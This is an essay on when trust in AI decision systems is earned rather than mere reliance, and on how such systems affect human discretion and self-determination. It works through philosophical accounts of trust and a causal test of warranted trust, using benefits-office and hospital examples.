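# Earned trust in AI systems and the protection of human self-determination in decisions

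## Trust, reliance and discretion

Governments, banks, hospitals and employers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to advise on or make decisions about people, such as who gets credit, which patient a doctor sees first and who keeps a benefit. Many people also consult these systems about their private lives. Researchers in philosophy, law and psychology ask when a system has earned people's trust and when people trust it merely because it is polished or fluent. They also ask how these systems affect self-determination, or personal autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own judgment and values. Self-determination is at stake for both the decision-maker, who decides with the system's help, and the affected person, who has to live with the decision.

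For example, a claimant might apply to a benefits office for help with his rent. He works irregular hours, and his file is missing two months of bank statements. The regulations fix the income limit but let the office accept an incomplete file if the claimant has a "good reason". The caseworker also sees a risk score of 82 out of 100, which an AI system computed by comparing this claim with past claims that turned out to be false. She can pay, refuse, or ask for more evidence, which would take six weeks, though the rent is due in two.

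### What trust adds to reliance

Suppose she refuses the claim because of the score. She has then relied on it, because she acted on the assumption that it works as predicted, but she may not have trusted it. She may think the score is poor and follow it anyway because managers question staff who overrule it. Reliance does not require certainty either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adopts the philosopher Richard Holton's view that relying on an event means planning on it, even with doubts. The claimant also relies on the office, because nobody else will pay his rent, and he may do so while expecting the worst. Annette Baier wrote in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the essay that brought the topic into modern moral philosophy, that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." Her example was a shopper who keeps buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on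 its shelves.

To trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to their actions in some matter, in the expectation that they will do what they should. Baier distinguished trust from reliance by what happens when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If Kant had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them. A claimant who finds out that the caseworker never opened his file has a kind of grievance that Kant's neighbours would not have had.

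Trust involves accepting a risk, so checking tends to weaken it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car the whole way, by which point the trust seems to be gone. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car, by contrast, leaves the trust intact. Nobody has specified how much monitoring is too much, but the same distinction applies to caseworkers who use an AI system's scores. A caseworker who works through every file herself before glancing at the score is not trusting it, while one who does trust it can still be glad that claimants have a right of appeal.

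Some theorists think trust adds little to reliance. On their view, trusting people means judging that the risk of relying on them is low. Such views cannot explain why the claimant has a grievance and Kant's neighbours have none, and most of the philosophical debate has been about what else trust involves.

For Baier, a person who trusts depends on the other's goodwill rather than on their habits or fear of punishment. She therefore described trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Karen Jones, another philosopher of trust, added in 1996 that the trusting person also expects the other to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects two kinds of objection. Goodwill seems unnecessary for trust, because people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers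 wish them well. It also seems insufficient, because a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Jones eventually gave up the account. She was unwilling to read goodwill narrowly, as friendly feeling, and she thought that a reading broad enough to cover conscientiousness and the like would turn it into "a meaningless catchall".

Katherine Hawley based trust on commitment rather than goodwill. In an example of hers that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, a colleague misjudges quantities, always brings too much lunch, and lets you eat the rest. You rely on the leftovers, but the colleague has made no commitment to provide them, so you have no complaint on a day when there are none. If the two of you regularly eat together and have discussed tomorrow's menu, you may well feel betrayed. For Hawley, to trust people to do something is to believe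 that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it, while to distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. This explains why there are many people we neither trust nor distrust. The claimant does not rely on his neighbour to pay his rent, but he does not distrust the neighbour either, because the neighbour has no commitment to pay it. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) later kept the commitment but dropped the reliance, so that trust becomes a belief about what would follow if one did rely. On that view, the claimant could have trusted the office before he filed a claim.

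Hawley's account seems to fit dealings with institutions better. The claimant does not have to believe that the caseworker is fond of him, because the office has a duty to decide his claim properly and he can hold it to that. The account fits small children less well, since they trust their parents without any notion of a commitment. Neither account easily explains trust in the risk score, which has no will and has made no commitment.

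### Who trusts whom with what

People rarely trust one another without limit. Baier analyses trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Others write that A trusts B to do X. The third part matters because B can fail by doing more than B was trusted to do. In Baier's example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if she means well, she has been untrustworthy as a babysitter.

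Some philosophers resist treating this form as the basic one. Paul Faulkner points out that an infant simply trusts its mother, with no task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love and friendship, which hardly anyone would break down into loving a person for this or that. They may be right about intimates, but in an office most mistakes concern the third place, what someone or something is trusted to do. The caseworker might sensibly trust the score to sort files by how closely they resemble past false claims. It does not follow that she should trust it to settle whether this man had a good reason for losing his bank statements. She can easily mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the second, especially on a busy day.

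The case is also harder to fit into the three-place form than most of Baier's examples. In those, people entrust something they care about, such as a child or a stamp collection, and could lose it themselves. Here, the caseworker who trusts the score risks some embarrassment and perhaps a reprimand, while the claimant risks his home. Because the risk is mostly his, the caseworker's willingness to accept it is weak evidence that it is reasonable.

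### Trustworthiness, and when trust is warranted

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is the property of being able to do, and actually doing, what one is trusted to do. Either can exist without the other, since people sometimes trust frauds and suspect honest employees. Jones's *From Trust to Trustworthiness* compares the pair to fear and danger, in that trust fits the trustworthy as fear fits the dangerous. The two therefore cannot be defined separately. If trust means confidence in someone's integrity, a record of getting the job done is not enough to make that person trustworthy. Jones proposes that trustworthy people are competent and that another person's dependence on them directly moves them to act. She adds that this kind of trustworthiness falls short of a virtue. Baier (1991) makes the same point in *Trust*, noting that the members of a death squad may be wholly trustworthy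 to one another. The first thing to check is therefore the purpose of the enterprise. A benefits office whose real aim was to cut spending by wearing claimants down would not improve if its staff could trust their software.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three things people can mean when they call trust warranted. Trust is justified when it is rational, most obviously because good evidence supports it. It is well-grounded when the person or thing trusted is actually trustworthy. It is plausible when the conditions for trust exist, which they do not between people who feel only antagonism toward each other.

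Trust can be justified without being well-grounded, and the reverse is also possible. If a caseworker in a benefits office has read a careful audit of the scoring system, but a faulty update ruined the scores last night, her trust this morning is justified but not well-grounded. Her colleague has read nothing and trusts the system because the screen looks professional. If the update had gone well, his trust would be well-grounded by luck, but still unjustified. His case is the reason for a stricter, causal definition of warranted trust, which requires that the system's trustworthiness produce the trust. A claimant whose benefits the office has already cut off once by mistake may be unable to trust the new software, whatever the evidence about it, because he cannot make himself trust it by deciding to.

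Trust can also be justified by the good that people hope it will do, rather than by past evidence. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting something to go wrong, because they hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. This reasoning does not obviously apply to a risk score, which does not become more reliable because someone trusts it.

### Discretion

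In November 1956 the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart read a paper to a seminar of Harvard law professors, who worried that officials' freedom to choose might conflict with the rule of law. The paper, *Discretion* (2013), went unpublished for more than half a century. It opens with five questions, including which values discretion threatens and which it promotes. Geoffrey Shaw reconstructs the argument and the seminar in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* (2013).

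Hart placed discretion between whim and the mechanical application of a rule. A guest who chooses a martini over a sherry because he likes it better exercises no discretion, since he appeals to no principle that anyone could criticise. Neither does a man who wants to sharpen a pencil and finds a knife, three spoons and two forks in the drawer. He chooses correctly, but only one choice was sensible. Hart's positive example is a young hostess deciding whether to lay the old silver knives at her first dinner party. The knives are beautiful but heavy, blunt and perhaps a little showy, and one guest is an elderly judge with shaky hands. She has several aims and no rule that ranks them, and she cannot be sure how the evening will go. So she weighs the considerations, asks an experienced friend, and decides. Her decision may be better described as wise or sound than as right, and she can justify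 it afterwards by explaining how she reached it, even if the dinner goes badly.

Discretion is the authority to settle a question that rules fixed in advance do not settle. The caseworker applies a fixed rule when she compares the claimant's earnings with the income limit. She comes much closer to exercising discretion when she decides whether he had a good reason for the missing statements. If she turned him down because she disliked his manner, she would be acting on personal preference, which an official is not entitled to do. Hart assumed that officials to whom the law leaves a choice will choose responsibly, with regard to their office.

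The office could write better rules, but only up to a point if Hart was right. He thought rule-makers were limited "because we are men not gods". They cannot foresee every case, which he called relative ignorance of fact, and their aims are partly undecided, which he called relative indeterminacy of aim. A town that bans vehicles from its park, for example, knows that it wants peace and quiet, and has buses and motor cars in mind. It has not considered a child's electric toy car, which is fast, great fun and moderately dangerous to old people. Because the town has never decided how much peace it would give up for that sort of pleasure, the rule alone cannot determine whether the toy car should be allowed.

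A good AI risk score reduces only one of the two handicaps, ignorance of fact, because it improves the guess about whether a claim is false. Indeterminacy of aim remains. The office must still decide how many honest claimants to keep waiting in order to catch one dishonest one, and that depends on what the benefit is for. Whoever picks the score above which staff must refuse a claim has made this decision, perhaps without noticing.

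H. L. A. Hart did not convince everyone in the room that discretion carries its own discipline. Henry Hart, a Harvard professor, tended to use the word to mean fairly free choice, and looked for outside checks such as elections and powers of review. Shaw also criticizes the essay for never explaining in detail how the demand for reasons constrains the choice. Both doubts seem fair, since a caseworker can cite considerations that had no influence on her.

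Baier argued in her 1991 lectures that "to trust is to give discretionary powers to the trusted". The truster lets the other decide how best to look after what is entrusted, and waits a while before asking for an account. This holds even for small errands. A reader of her earlier essay objected that a parent who sends a child to post a letter hands over no discretion. Baier replied that in Washington the authorities seal the mailboxes on Inauguration Day, and that the parent trusts the child to do something sensible if the mailbox is shut, such as bringing the letter home.

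Baier refused to equate trustworthiness with the mechanical dependability of "a well-programmed robot". A husband who has given his bank a standing order for birthday flowers is dependable, but his wife would say she trusts him to remember only with some irony. Baier considered it a misuse of discretion to fall back on an automatic pilot, as well as to use discretion recklessly. A caseworker who refuses every claim that scores above 80 would clearly be misusing her discretion in the first way, however consistent she was.

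Handing over discretion also makes harm easier to hide. A surgeon or plumber who does bad work can pass it off as an honest judgment that turned out badly, and so keep the customer's trust and the opportunity to do more harm. Baier concluded that trust makes people especially vulnerable to harm they have not yet noticed. The claimant is vulnerable in this way because he receives the same letter whether his claim was refused carefully or carelessly.

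Philip Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, combines Hart's and Baier's ideas and applies them to software. He imagines a clinician who once used a little data and her own observation to decide whether a frail patient should have a certain treatment, and who now decides largely by a colour-coded risk score. She has transferred part of her discretionary authority. Nickel regards this transfer as a significant kind of trust when it rests on reasonable expectations of what the system will and should do. A program that adds up a claimant's wages involves no such transfer, because arithmetic leaves no room for discretion.

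The score is different because, if the caseworker relies on it to settle whether the missing statements matter, she gives away a judgment that the law assigned to her office and that the claimant may have trusted her to make. He has not agreed to this and may not know that there is a score. It is also unclear whether software can hold the discretion she gave up or whether it has passed to the people who built the system and set its thresholds.

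## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

Suppose a company sells a hospital a score that predicts which patients will need readmission within 30 days of discharge. The company advertises the score as reliable on every ward, although it tested it on medical patients and very few surgical ones. On the surgical ward, the score regularly rates high-risk patients as low risk. A surgeon there had planned to keep a man in for two more days after a bowel operation. She sees that the score rates him as low risk and sends him home, and four days later he returns with sepsis. One such case would prove little, because even with a good score, some patients correctly rated as low risk will be readmitted. But this score regularly fails for surgical patients, even though the company said it was reliable for them.

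Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon misled by an AI system's score had trusted it, and so was let down much as she might have been by a colleague, or had only relied on it, as she relies on a lift.

### The category-error argument

Much of the dispute concerns guidelines for "trustworthy AI" that an expert group set up by the European Commission published in 2019. As Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reads them, they ask people to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. One member of the group, Thomas Metzinger, dismissed its guiding idea as "conceptual nonsense", a remark that Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, quote before defending the idea. The sceptical argument, put together from Ryan and from a later paper by Pepijn Al, runs as follows:

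1. Someone who trusts another, rather than merely relying on them, expects more than performance. She expects goodwill, or a sense of obligation for which the other can answer, or a readiness to respond to the fact that she is counting on them.
2. People can therefore trust only what is capable of at least one of these.
3. AI systems are capable of none of them.
4. So nobody can trust an AI system, and to call one trustworthy, or untrustworthy, is a category error, like giving a number a colour.
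5. Calling a system trustworthy also treats it as something that could take the blame, which helps the people who built and deployed it to escape theirs.
6. People should therefore speak of "reliable AI" and keep trust for persons and organisations.

Ryan breaks trust down into five parts. The person who trusts is confident that the other will do something, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they fail. She may also feel betrayed, not just disappointed, when they fail, and she expects them to act from goodwill or a commitment to her. The surgeon's attitude to the score could easily include confidence, a belief in its competence, and vulnerability. Theorists who equate trust with a favourable prediction would require only these three parts, but Ryan answers that they are describing reliance. He uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his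 staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Women who know this can rely on him, and he can disappoint them, but he cannot betray them because they never trusted him.

Ryan argues that an AI system, like the employer, can only be relied on, because it cannot care that anyone is counting on it and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. Ryan was writing about narrow AI, systems built for a limited task, and set general AI aside as speculative. Changes in technology could therefore falsify the claim that AI systems lack goodwill and responsibility, but not the claim about what trust requires.

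A separate objection is that talk of trust draws blame away from developers. Some would excuse developers whatever the vocabulary. Andreas Matthias, whom Ryan discusses, argued that it would be unfair to hold designers responsible for harm done by systems that learn and that nobody fully controls. Ryan rightly replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to disown a crash because the car's software made the decision. Whether talk of trust makes such excuses more likely to succeed is an empirical question. Nickel suspects that blame gets lost for more ordinary reasons, such as the number of people who design, install and maintain a system. Both explanations are conjectures, and neither Ryan nor Nickel tests them.

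On Ryan's account, the surgeon at the hospital relied on the score and trusted the company, much as people who buy on eBay rely on its algorithms and trust eBay to protect them from fraud. The company broke her trust and, on this account, has to answer for the harm.

### What trust is for

Many people say they trust their navigation app, and nobody finds it odd to trust a dog or a court, which seems to count against the view that AI can only be relied on. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, the philosopher Pepijn Al (2023) answers such objections by asking what trust does for people. He draws on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, who explain trust as a way of coping with the vulnerability of depending on others. A friend who learns that you are counting on her has an extra reason to keep your secret, so trusting her makes depending on her somewhat safer. Trusting a car does not make it less likely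 to break down. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary for general readers, Al adds that YouTube does not recommend better videos to people who trust it.

In Al's view, dogs and institutions pass this test because they can respond to trust. A hospital responds through its staff, so a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if its care were perfect. This is surprising, and most patients would probably choose that hospital over a warm but careless one. Al could reply that they would be choosing which hospital to rely on, not which to trust.

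Trust also lets the surgeon stop checking the risk score, which saves her time even if the score doesn't respond to her attitude. Responsiveness would even be a defect in a risk score, since the hospital needs the score to work equally well for doctors who distrust it. Pepijn Al agrees with Ryan on the sepsis case, for the additional reason that blame can change how the company acts in future but has no effect on the score.

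### The authority of doctors

Joshua Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, agrees that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy. He worries mainly about how relying on them will affect patients' trust in their doctors. A doctor who uses a stethoscope still makes the judgment, because she interprets what she hears. If a system becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have a duty to defer to it, as they would to any source they knew to be more accurate. The patient will still see a doctor, but he will depend on the judgment of a system that cannot have obligations to him. Nickel points out that this worry hardly depends on the category-error argument. A sufficiently accurate system could displace trust in doctors whether or not people can trust the system.

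On this view, the man with sepsis had lost something before he fell ill, because he had trusted the surgeon and she had in effect left the decision to the score. This would be true even if the score had been right. Hatherley would hold the designers, the hospital and the surgeon responsible for the error itself.

The duty to defer is less automatic than the argument requires. The surgeon may know that the score is more accurate than she is on average, and also know that this patient has looked grey since breakfast, which the score leaves out. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, count justified deference as only one of three approaches to such conflicts in the current debate. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, disputes the other premise, arguing that medical AI would qualify as trustworthy under at least one philosophical account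 of trust between agents. Nickel expects doctors to take on larger roles as researchers and managers of care, which may reassure doctors more than it reassures patients.

### Relying without checking

The simplest way to allow for trust in AI is to define trust less demandingly. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) defines "simple trust" as the willingness to rely on someone or something without control, that is, without gathering and processing further information about whether it is reliable. "Reflective trust" is the belief that the other has qualities that justify such reliance, and "paradigmatic trust" combines this belief with the willingness. None of the three requires the trusted party to have a will.

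Nickel quotes their medical example, in which a physician works with a system and forms beliefs about its performance and typical errors. After enough trials, she keeps using it without updating those beliefs, and from then on she trusts it. The idea turns the old observation that checking tends to drive out trust into a definition of trust.

The definition probably captures nothing beyond reliance. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the dispute, Durán and Pozzi (2025) ask why relying on something should require constant monitoring. Most people, for example, have relied on a bedside lamp for years without checking whether it is reliable. Nickel objects that simple trust concerns only the physician's own habits. The physician doesn't hold the system to any standard it ought to meet, so she can blame only herself if her trust proves unwise.

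In the sepsis case, the surgeon trusted the score from the day she stopped comparing its colours with her patients' outcomes. On the simple account, nobody wronged her by breaking that trust. The company may still have wronged her and the patient by advertising falsely, but that conclusion has to rest on consumer law or general ethics, not on simple trust.

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, takes the idea further by treating reliance as the basic relation and trust as a measurable property of it. This property reflects how efficiently a person relies on a system, for instance with how little monitoring. All reliance then involves some trust, so the two are no longer opposed. Researchers could measure the surgeon's trust by observing how often the surgeon opens a patient's chart before accepting a green label. Because a surgeon who never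 opens it may be efficient but badly mistaken, Ferrario also requires that reliance be appropriate and based on what the system can actually do.

### Trusting the makers through the score

Nickel agrees with the sceptics that trust involves expectations about what the other ought to do, but he argues that such expectations can also apply to things without minds. When people say that a clock ought to keep time, they mean that keeping time is what clocks are for. In the same way, a readmission score ought to predict readmissions. When the surgeon hands over her discretionary authority, she trusts the score because she has this expectation of it and also predicts how well it will do. If she had followed it only because the hospital left her no good alternative, she would not have trusted it.

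Someone must then be obligated to ensure that the score deserves this authority. The score cannot bear this obligation, so Nickel calls it the obligation's object. The score's makers bear the obligation, and they owe it to the clinician whose authority they have taken over. Anyone who brings a new device into a hospital has general duties of care, but the makers have a more specific duty because they invited the clinician to hand over a judgment. They can deserve moral blame if they advertised the score as reliable for that purpose and it was not.

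The surgeon has probably never met the people who made the software behind the score and could not name any of them. Nickel does not think this rules out trust. Someone in quarantine may come to trust whoever delivers their parcels without knowing whether it is one courier or several. A harder problem is that how good software is does not always reflect how good its engineers are, so judging the score is not the same as judging them. Nickel suggests that the surgeon trusts the makers through the score, somewhat as a listener forms a view of an unknown composer through the music.

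Durán and Pozzi find it unclear who or what is being trusted on this account, and Nickel does leave open whether trusting the score is anything more than trusting its makers. Margit Sutrop, whose view they also discuss, says it is not, and that people who speak of trusting AI are really speaking of trusting the people and institutions behind it. Durán and Pozzi object that a system that keeps learning may do things its engineers could not have foreseen. This does not seem decisive, since dog owners often have to answer for bites they did not foresee. The objection does not arise in the hospital case, because the company knew which wards it had left out of its tests.

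Nickel's account describes the sepsis case most fully. The surgeon trusted the score and, through it, the company. The company wronged her by obtaining her authority with an assurance it had no grounds to give. It also wronged the patient, to whom Nickel thinks it owed due care as well. This does not excuse the surgeon. Nickel holds that a clinician should ask which question she is letting the system answer, whether there are good reasons to let it, whether those reasons are available to her, and whether the system's authority has proper limits. If the surgeon had asked for the reasons, she might have learned that they applied only to the medical wards.

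### Trustworthiness as proper function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, start from trustworthiness instead of trust. They propose that a person is trustworthy at a task to the extent that she is disposed to meet her obligations to do it. AI systems also have obligations of a kind, which come from their functions. A system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet the norms its function sets for that task. The context, including which tasks matter to the speakers, determines how close a system must come to this before people can truthfully call it trustworthy.

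An artefact gets its design function from its designer's intentions. It may also have an etiological function, which comes from the history of its kind. Knives have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut, which benefited their users and helps explain why knives still exist. Where the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one. They imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise even the most common tumours. It works exactly as its designers intended but is still untrustworthy, since cancer-diagnosis systems exist only because they find cancers.

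They use the same example against an attempt to extend Katherine Hawley's commitment account to machines. If a system's design plan determines its commitments, the bad system keeps all of them. Hawley's account also allows people to be trustworthy by making few commitments, but a self-driving car that refused every destination would hardly be trustworthy.

The account explains why official guidelines list so many virtues. Simion and Kelp argue that a credit score should be explainable because applicants need to know how to improve their standing, whereas a tumour detector may not need to be, since few patients could follow the explanation. The hospital's score also fails by this account. Readmission scores exist because they identify patients who are likely to return, and this one does not do so on the surgical ward, whatever its designers intended.

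However, the account does not identify anyone as wronged. A blunt knife falls short of a norm without wronging the cook, so the surgeon's complaint against the company needs a further basis, such as the one Nickel provides. The account also leaves unclear whose benefit counts. If hospitals keep buying readmission scores mainly because they free beds, then freeing beds is part of the scores' function, because it helps explain why they still exist. A score that sends sick people home may perform that function very well. New kinds of system have almost no history, so their norms would have to come from the designers' intentions, and the etiological function was supposed to correct that dependence on intentions.

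### Grounds for relying on a system

Durán and Pozzi use a definition common in this literature, that trust is reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment. Without choosing between the replies to the sceptics, they note that every reply assumes the system is somewhat reliable. They therefore also ask what justifies relying on software whose workings nobody can inspect.

One answer is computational reliabilism, which Durán helped to develop. On this view, a person can be justified in believing a system's outputs if the process behind them yields scientifically valuable results more often than not. Evidence for this can come from technical testing, the scientific knowledge built into the system, and scrutiny by other researchers. Durán and Pozzi illustrate such scrutiny with the case of baricitinib, a drug that BenevolentAI's software identified as promising against COVID-19.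 Other researchers warned that it might increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the company's team agreed to be cautious about giving it to those patients.

An advertisement is not evidence of any of these kinds. By this standard, the score's test results could justify reliance on it by a physician on a medical ward, but not by the surgeon. "More often than not" is a low bar for a hospital, since a score could meet it and be wrong about four patients in ten. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge that a system that is reliable overall may classify a patient with cancer as healthy, and that it is unclear whether doctors may go on relying on it afterwards. They also warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which a system's apparent reliability depends on the few indicators that happen to be available.

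### Language models and agents

Some philosophers argue that AI systems have at least some of what trust requires. *Intentional machines*, by Starke and colleagues, defends trust in medical AI as a matter of reliability, competence and intentions, which it says the technology can carry. Durán and Pozzi report that Starke and colleagues compare such technology to a Berlin key, which enforces a house rule because its user cannot remove it from the lock without locking the door. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, similarly argues that AI systems have intentionality derived from the people who design and use them. He adds that as people become more vulnerable to these systems, it becomes less plausible that they merely rely on them. He concedes that vulnerability is not enough for trust, since people are vulnerable to tornadoes but do not resent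 them. But if the score's intentions derive from people, the surgeon can take her complaint to those people. In the sepsis case, at least, that leads back to the company.

Language models, which generate text in reply to a prompt, and agents, which use such models to carry out tasks, make the sceptics' position harder to defend. Pepijn Al's test was whether a system responds to being trusted. If a user tells a language model that she is counting on it, its reply may change, because the reply depends on the wording of the prompt. A sceptic will say that the model responds to the sentence and not to her trust, but a friend also has only her words and behaviour to go on. The sceptic would have to show that the thought of her dependence influences the friend and that no such thought influences the model, which is hard to establish from the conversation alone.

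The sceptic also cannot dismiss the model's response just because training produced it. Al accepts that dogs can be trustworthy, and dogs owe much of their responsiveness to training. He contrasts them with a parrot that talks on command, which nobody would call trustworthy. Chen proposes designing training rewards so that AI agents learn to be reliable when people trust them. Perhaps the most important open question for the category-error argument is now whether an agent trained this way would resemble the dog or the parrot.

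Recent work has moved away from both extremes. Donati (2025), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, rejects both the view that trust in autonomous agents is simply misplaced and attempts to apply accounts of "genuine" trust to them. Ferrario expects that some scholars will always prefer a human-like notion of trust, especially because applications built on language models can be so persuasive, but he thinks reliance will prove more useful. A research brief by Eva Parashou treats the language model itself as the trusted party and lists its developers' credibility among the elements that shape a user's trust. This reverses Sutrop's view and has a drawback, because it treats the developer as a feature of the product when it should treat the developer as someone who owes the user something.

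Suppose the hospital replaces its score with an agent that writes to the surgeon, "I have checked his results and he can go home." Nickel's account extends fairly easily to this case. He argues that when software presents something as true, it falls under norms like those for human assertion, which commit a speaker to having good grounds. The company that deployed the agent to write such sentences can be held to that commitment, even if the agent cannot.

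### What the dispute changes

Much of the disagreement is about words. Ryan, Al, Sutrop and Nickel would all direct the surgeon's complaint to the company rather than to the score. A hospital could replace "trustworthy" with "reliable" in its purchasing rules and still run the same tests on the same product. Saying that the surgeon trusts the score also need not be a category error, if it means that she accepts the risk of depending on it and expects it to serve its purpose. Betrayal, apology and blame would still apply only between people and organisations.

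The word "reliable" may nevertheless cover too little. A score can predict readmissions well even though its makers decided, without telling anyone, that an unnecessary night in hospital is as bad as a missed infection. Zanotti and colleagues want "trustworthy AI" to cover such value judgments, and they treat trust in AI as distinct from trust between people, though the two share a common core. Ryan could make the same demands under other names, but purchasing rules that required only reliability would leave them out.

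The choice of theory affects the surgeon more directly. If she merely stopped monitoring the score, investigators will ask her why, and she may have to answer alone. If the company invited her to hand over a judgment, it had a duty to tell her truthfully where it had tested the score, and it now owes her an explanation. The hospital can write both duties into the contract whichever theory is right.

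A careful buyer would also look for different evidence under each theory. On Simion and Kelp's account, the hospital has reason to test the score on its own surgical patients, while on Al's it has reason to find out what the company does when a doctor reports an error. The hospital needs to do both, because conscientious engineers can produce a bad score, and a company can sell a good one and then stop maintaining it.

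## When trust in a system is warranted: a causal test

A hospital may test its score thoroughly and still have surgeons who trust it only because the screen looks clean. Under the causal definition, their trust is not warranted. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) states this definition precisely and outlines an experiment to test whether people's trust meets it.

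### Trust in a contract

The definitions involve a person H, an AI model M and a contract C, which states what H trusts M to do:

- M is trustworthy to C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. Without a perceived risk there is no trust.
- H's trust in M to C is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if someone could, in theory, alter M's ability to maintain C in such a way that H's trust would change. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted.
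- H distrusts M to C if H perceives M as not trustworthy to C and therefore does not accept the vulnerability. The distrust is warranted if M's inability to maintain C causes it.

The idea of a contract comes from Katherine Hawley's commitment account of trust, which the philosopher Jonathan Tallant developed further. Some contracts are legal, and Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, gives the example of an air traffic system that must calculate collisions correctly and within a set time. Others are social, as when shoppers expect product recommendations to be accurate and fair but do not expect an explanation. Every contract also has a context, so the hospital's readmission score could meet the contract "rank these patients correctly" on a medical ward but not on the surgical one.

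Some ordinary attitudes are hard to describe without contracts. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash on long ones full of images. A single trust rating would average these two firm expectations into a moderate one.

A system can also be useless under one contract and useful under a narrower one. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a system that answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. If its errors fall mainly on one group of loan applicants, and the loan officer learns which group, she can sensibly trust it for everyone else. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means trusting that the user can see what separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. This probably goes too far, because people sensibly trust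 a thermometer that is wrong once in a thousand readings without knowing which readings are wrong. Their conclusion is more plausible for systems that are often wrong.

Much research on trust does not meet the requirement of risk. The loan officer risks a default and the applicant risks an undeserved refusal, so both meet it. But a participant paid to say whether she trusts a model on a trivial task has nothing at stake, and Jacovi and colleagues hold that such experiments measure neither trust nor trustworthiness. They also count the applicant as trusting the system only if he can choose whether to use it, a choice that a benefits claimant seldom has.

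### The polished interface

Suppose someone trusts a system's predictions because its interface looks expensive. She will often be right, since a developer with a large budget can pay for both good design and good engineering. But the design does not make the predictions good. If the developer secretly made the predictions worse and left the interface alone, her trust would not change, so Jacovi and colleagues count it as unwarranted. If she had trusted the system because it predicted well, the same change would have reduced her trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Marzyeh Ghassemi and others in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without making the doctors significantly more accurate.

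This user's trust is unwarranted, but the system never fails the user as long as the developer keeps spending on engineering. In *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, Starke and Ienca explain why such trust should still worry us, using the example of a patient who trusts an excellent physician merely because the physician is a distant friend of the patient's sister-in-law. He gets the same good prescription as a patient who checked the physician's training and record, but someone who trusts without scrutiny is likely to trust a charlatan too. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, nevertheless think it too extreme to call only warranted trust ethically desirable, since unwarranted trust may sometimes benefit everyone involved. That is true of single occasions, but a hospital that will buy software for decades has more reason to care about the habit of trusting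 without scrutiny.

### Measuring, altering and measuring again

The experiment that Jacovi and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Alter the system's real trustworthiness, for instance by handicapping it, improving its predictions, or replacing it with an oracle that always gives the right answer.
3. Measure their trust again.

The amount of change that the alteration produces indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

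In a hypothetical example, a benefits office uses a system that recommends whether to pay each claim and is right in 90 of every 100 cases. One group of caseworkers sees only the recommendations, on a well-designed screen. A second group sees the same screen and a running record of how the installed system's past recommendations turned out. Each group accepts 85 of every 100 recommendations. The office then installs a system that is right in only 60 of every 100 cases. The screen stays the same, but the record now covers the new system. On the next 100 claims, the first group accepts 84 recommendations and the second accepts 62.

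Before the replacement, the two groups' acceptance rates were identical and looked sensible. The new system gave 30 fewer correct answers in every 100, yet the first group's acceptance fell by only one, which could easily be chance. Accuracy can therefore have had little to do with why those caseworkers accepted recommendations, so their trust in the system to recommend correctly was almost entirely unwarranted, even while the system was good. Of the 84 recommendations they now accept, at most 60 can be right, so at least 24 are wrong. The second group's acceptance fell by 23, which indicates that accuracy was a cause of their trust, and the record made this possible.

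The second group may still decide badly, because the 62 recommendations it accepts from a system that is right 60 times may be the wrong 62. The caseworkers know from the record how often the system errs, but not in which cases. If they accept recommendations at random, about 37 of the 62 will be right and 25 wrong.

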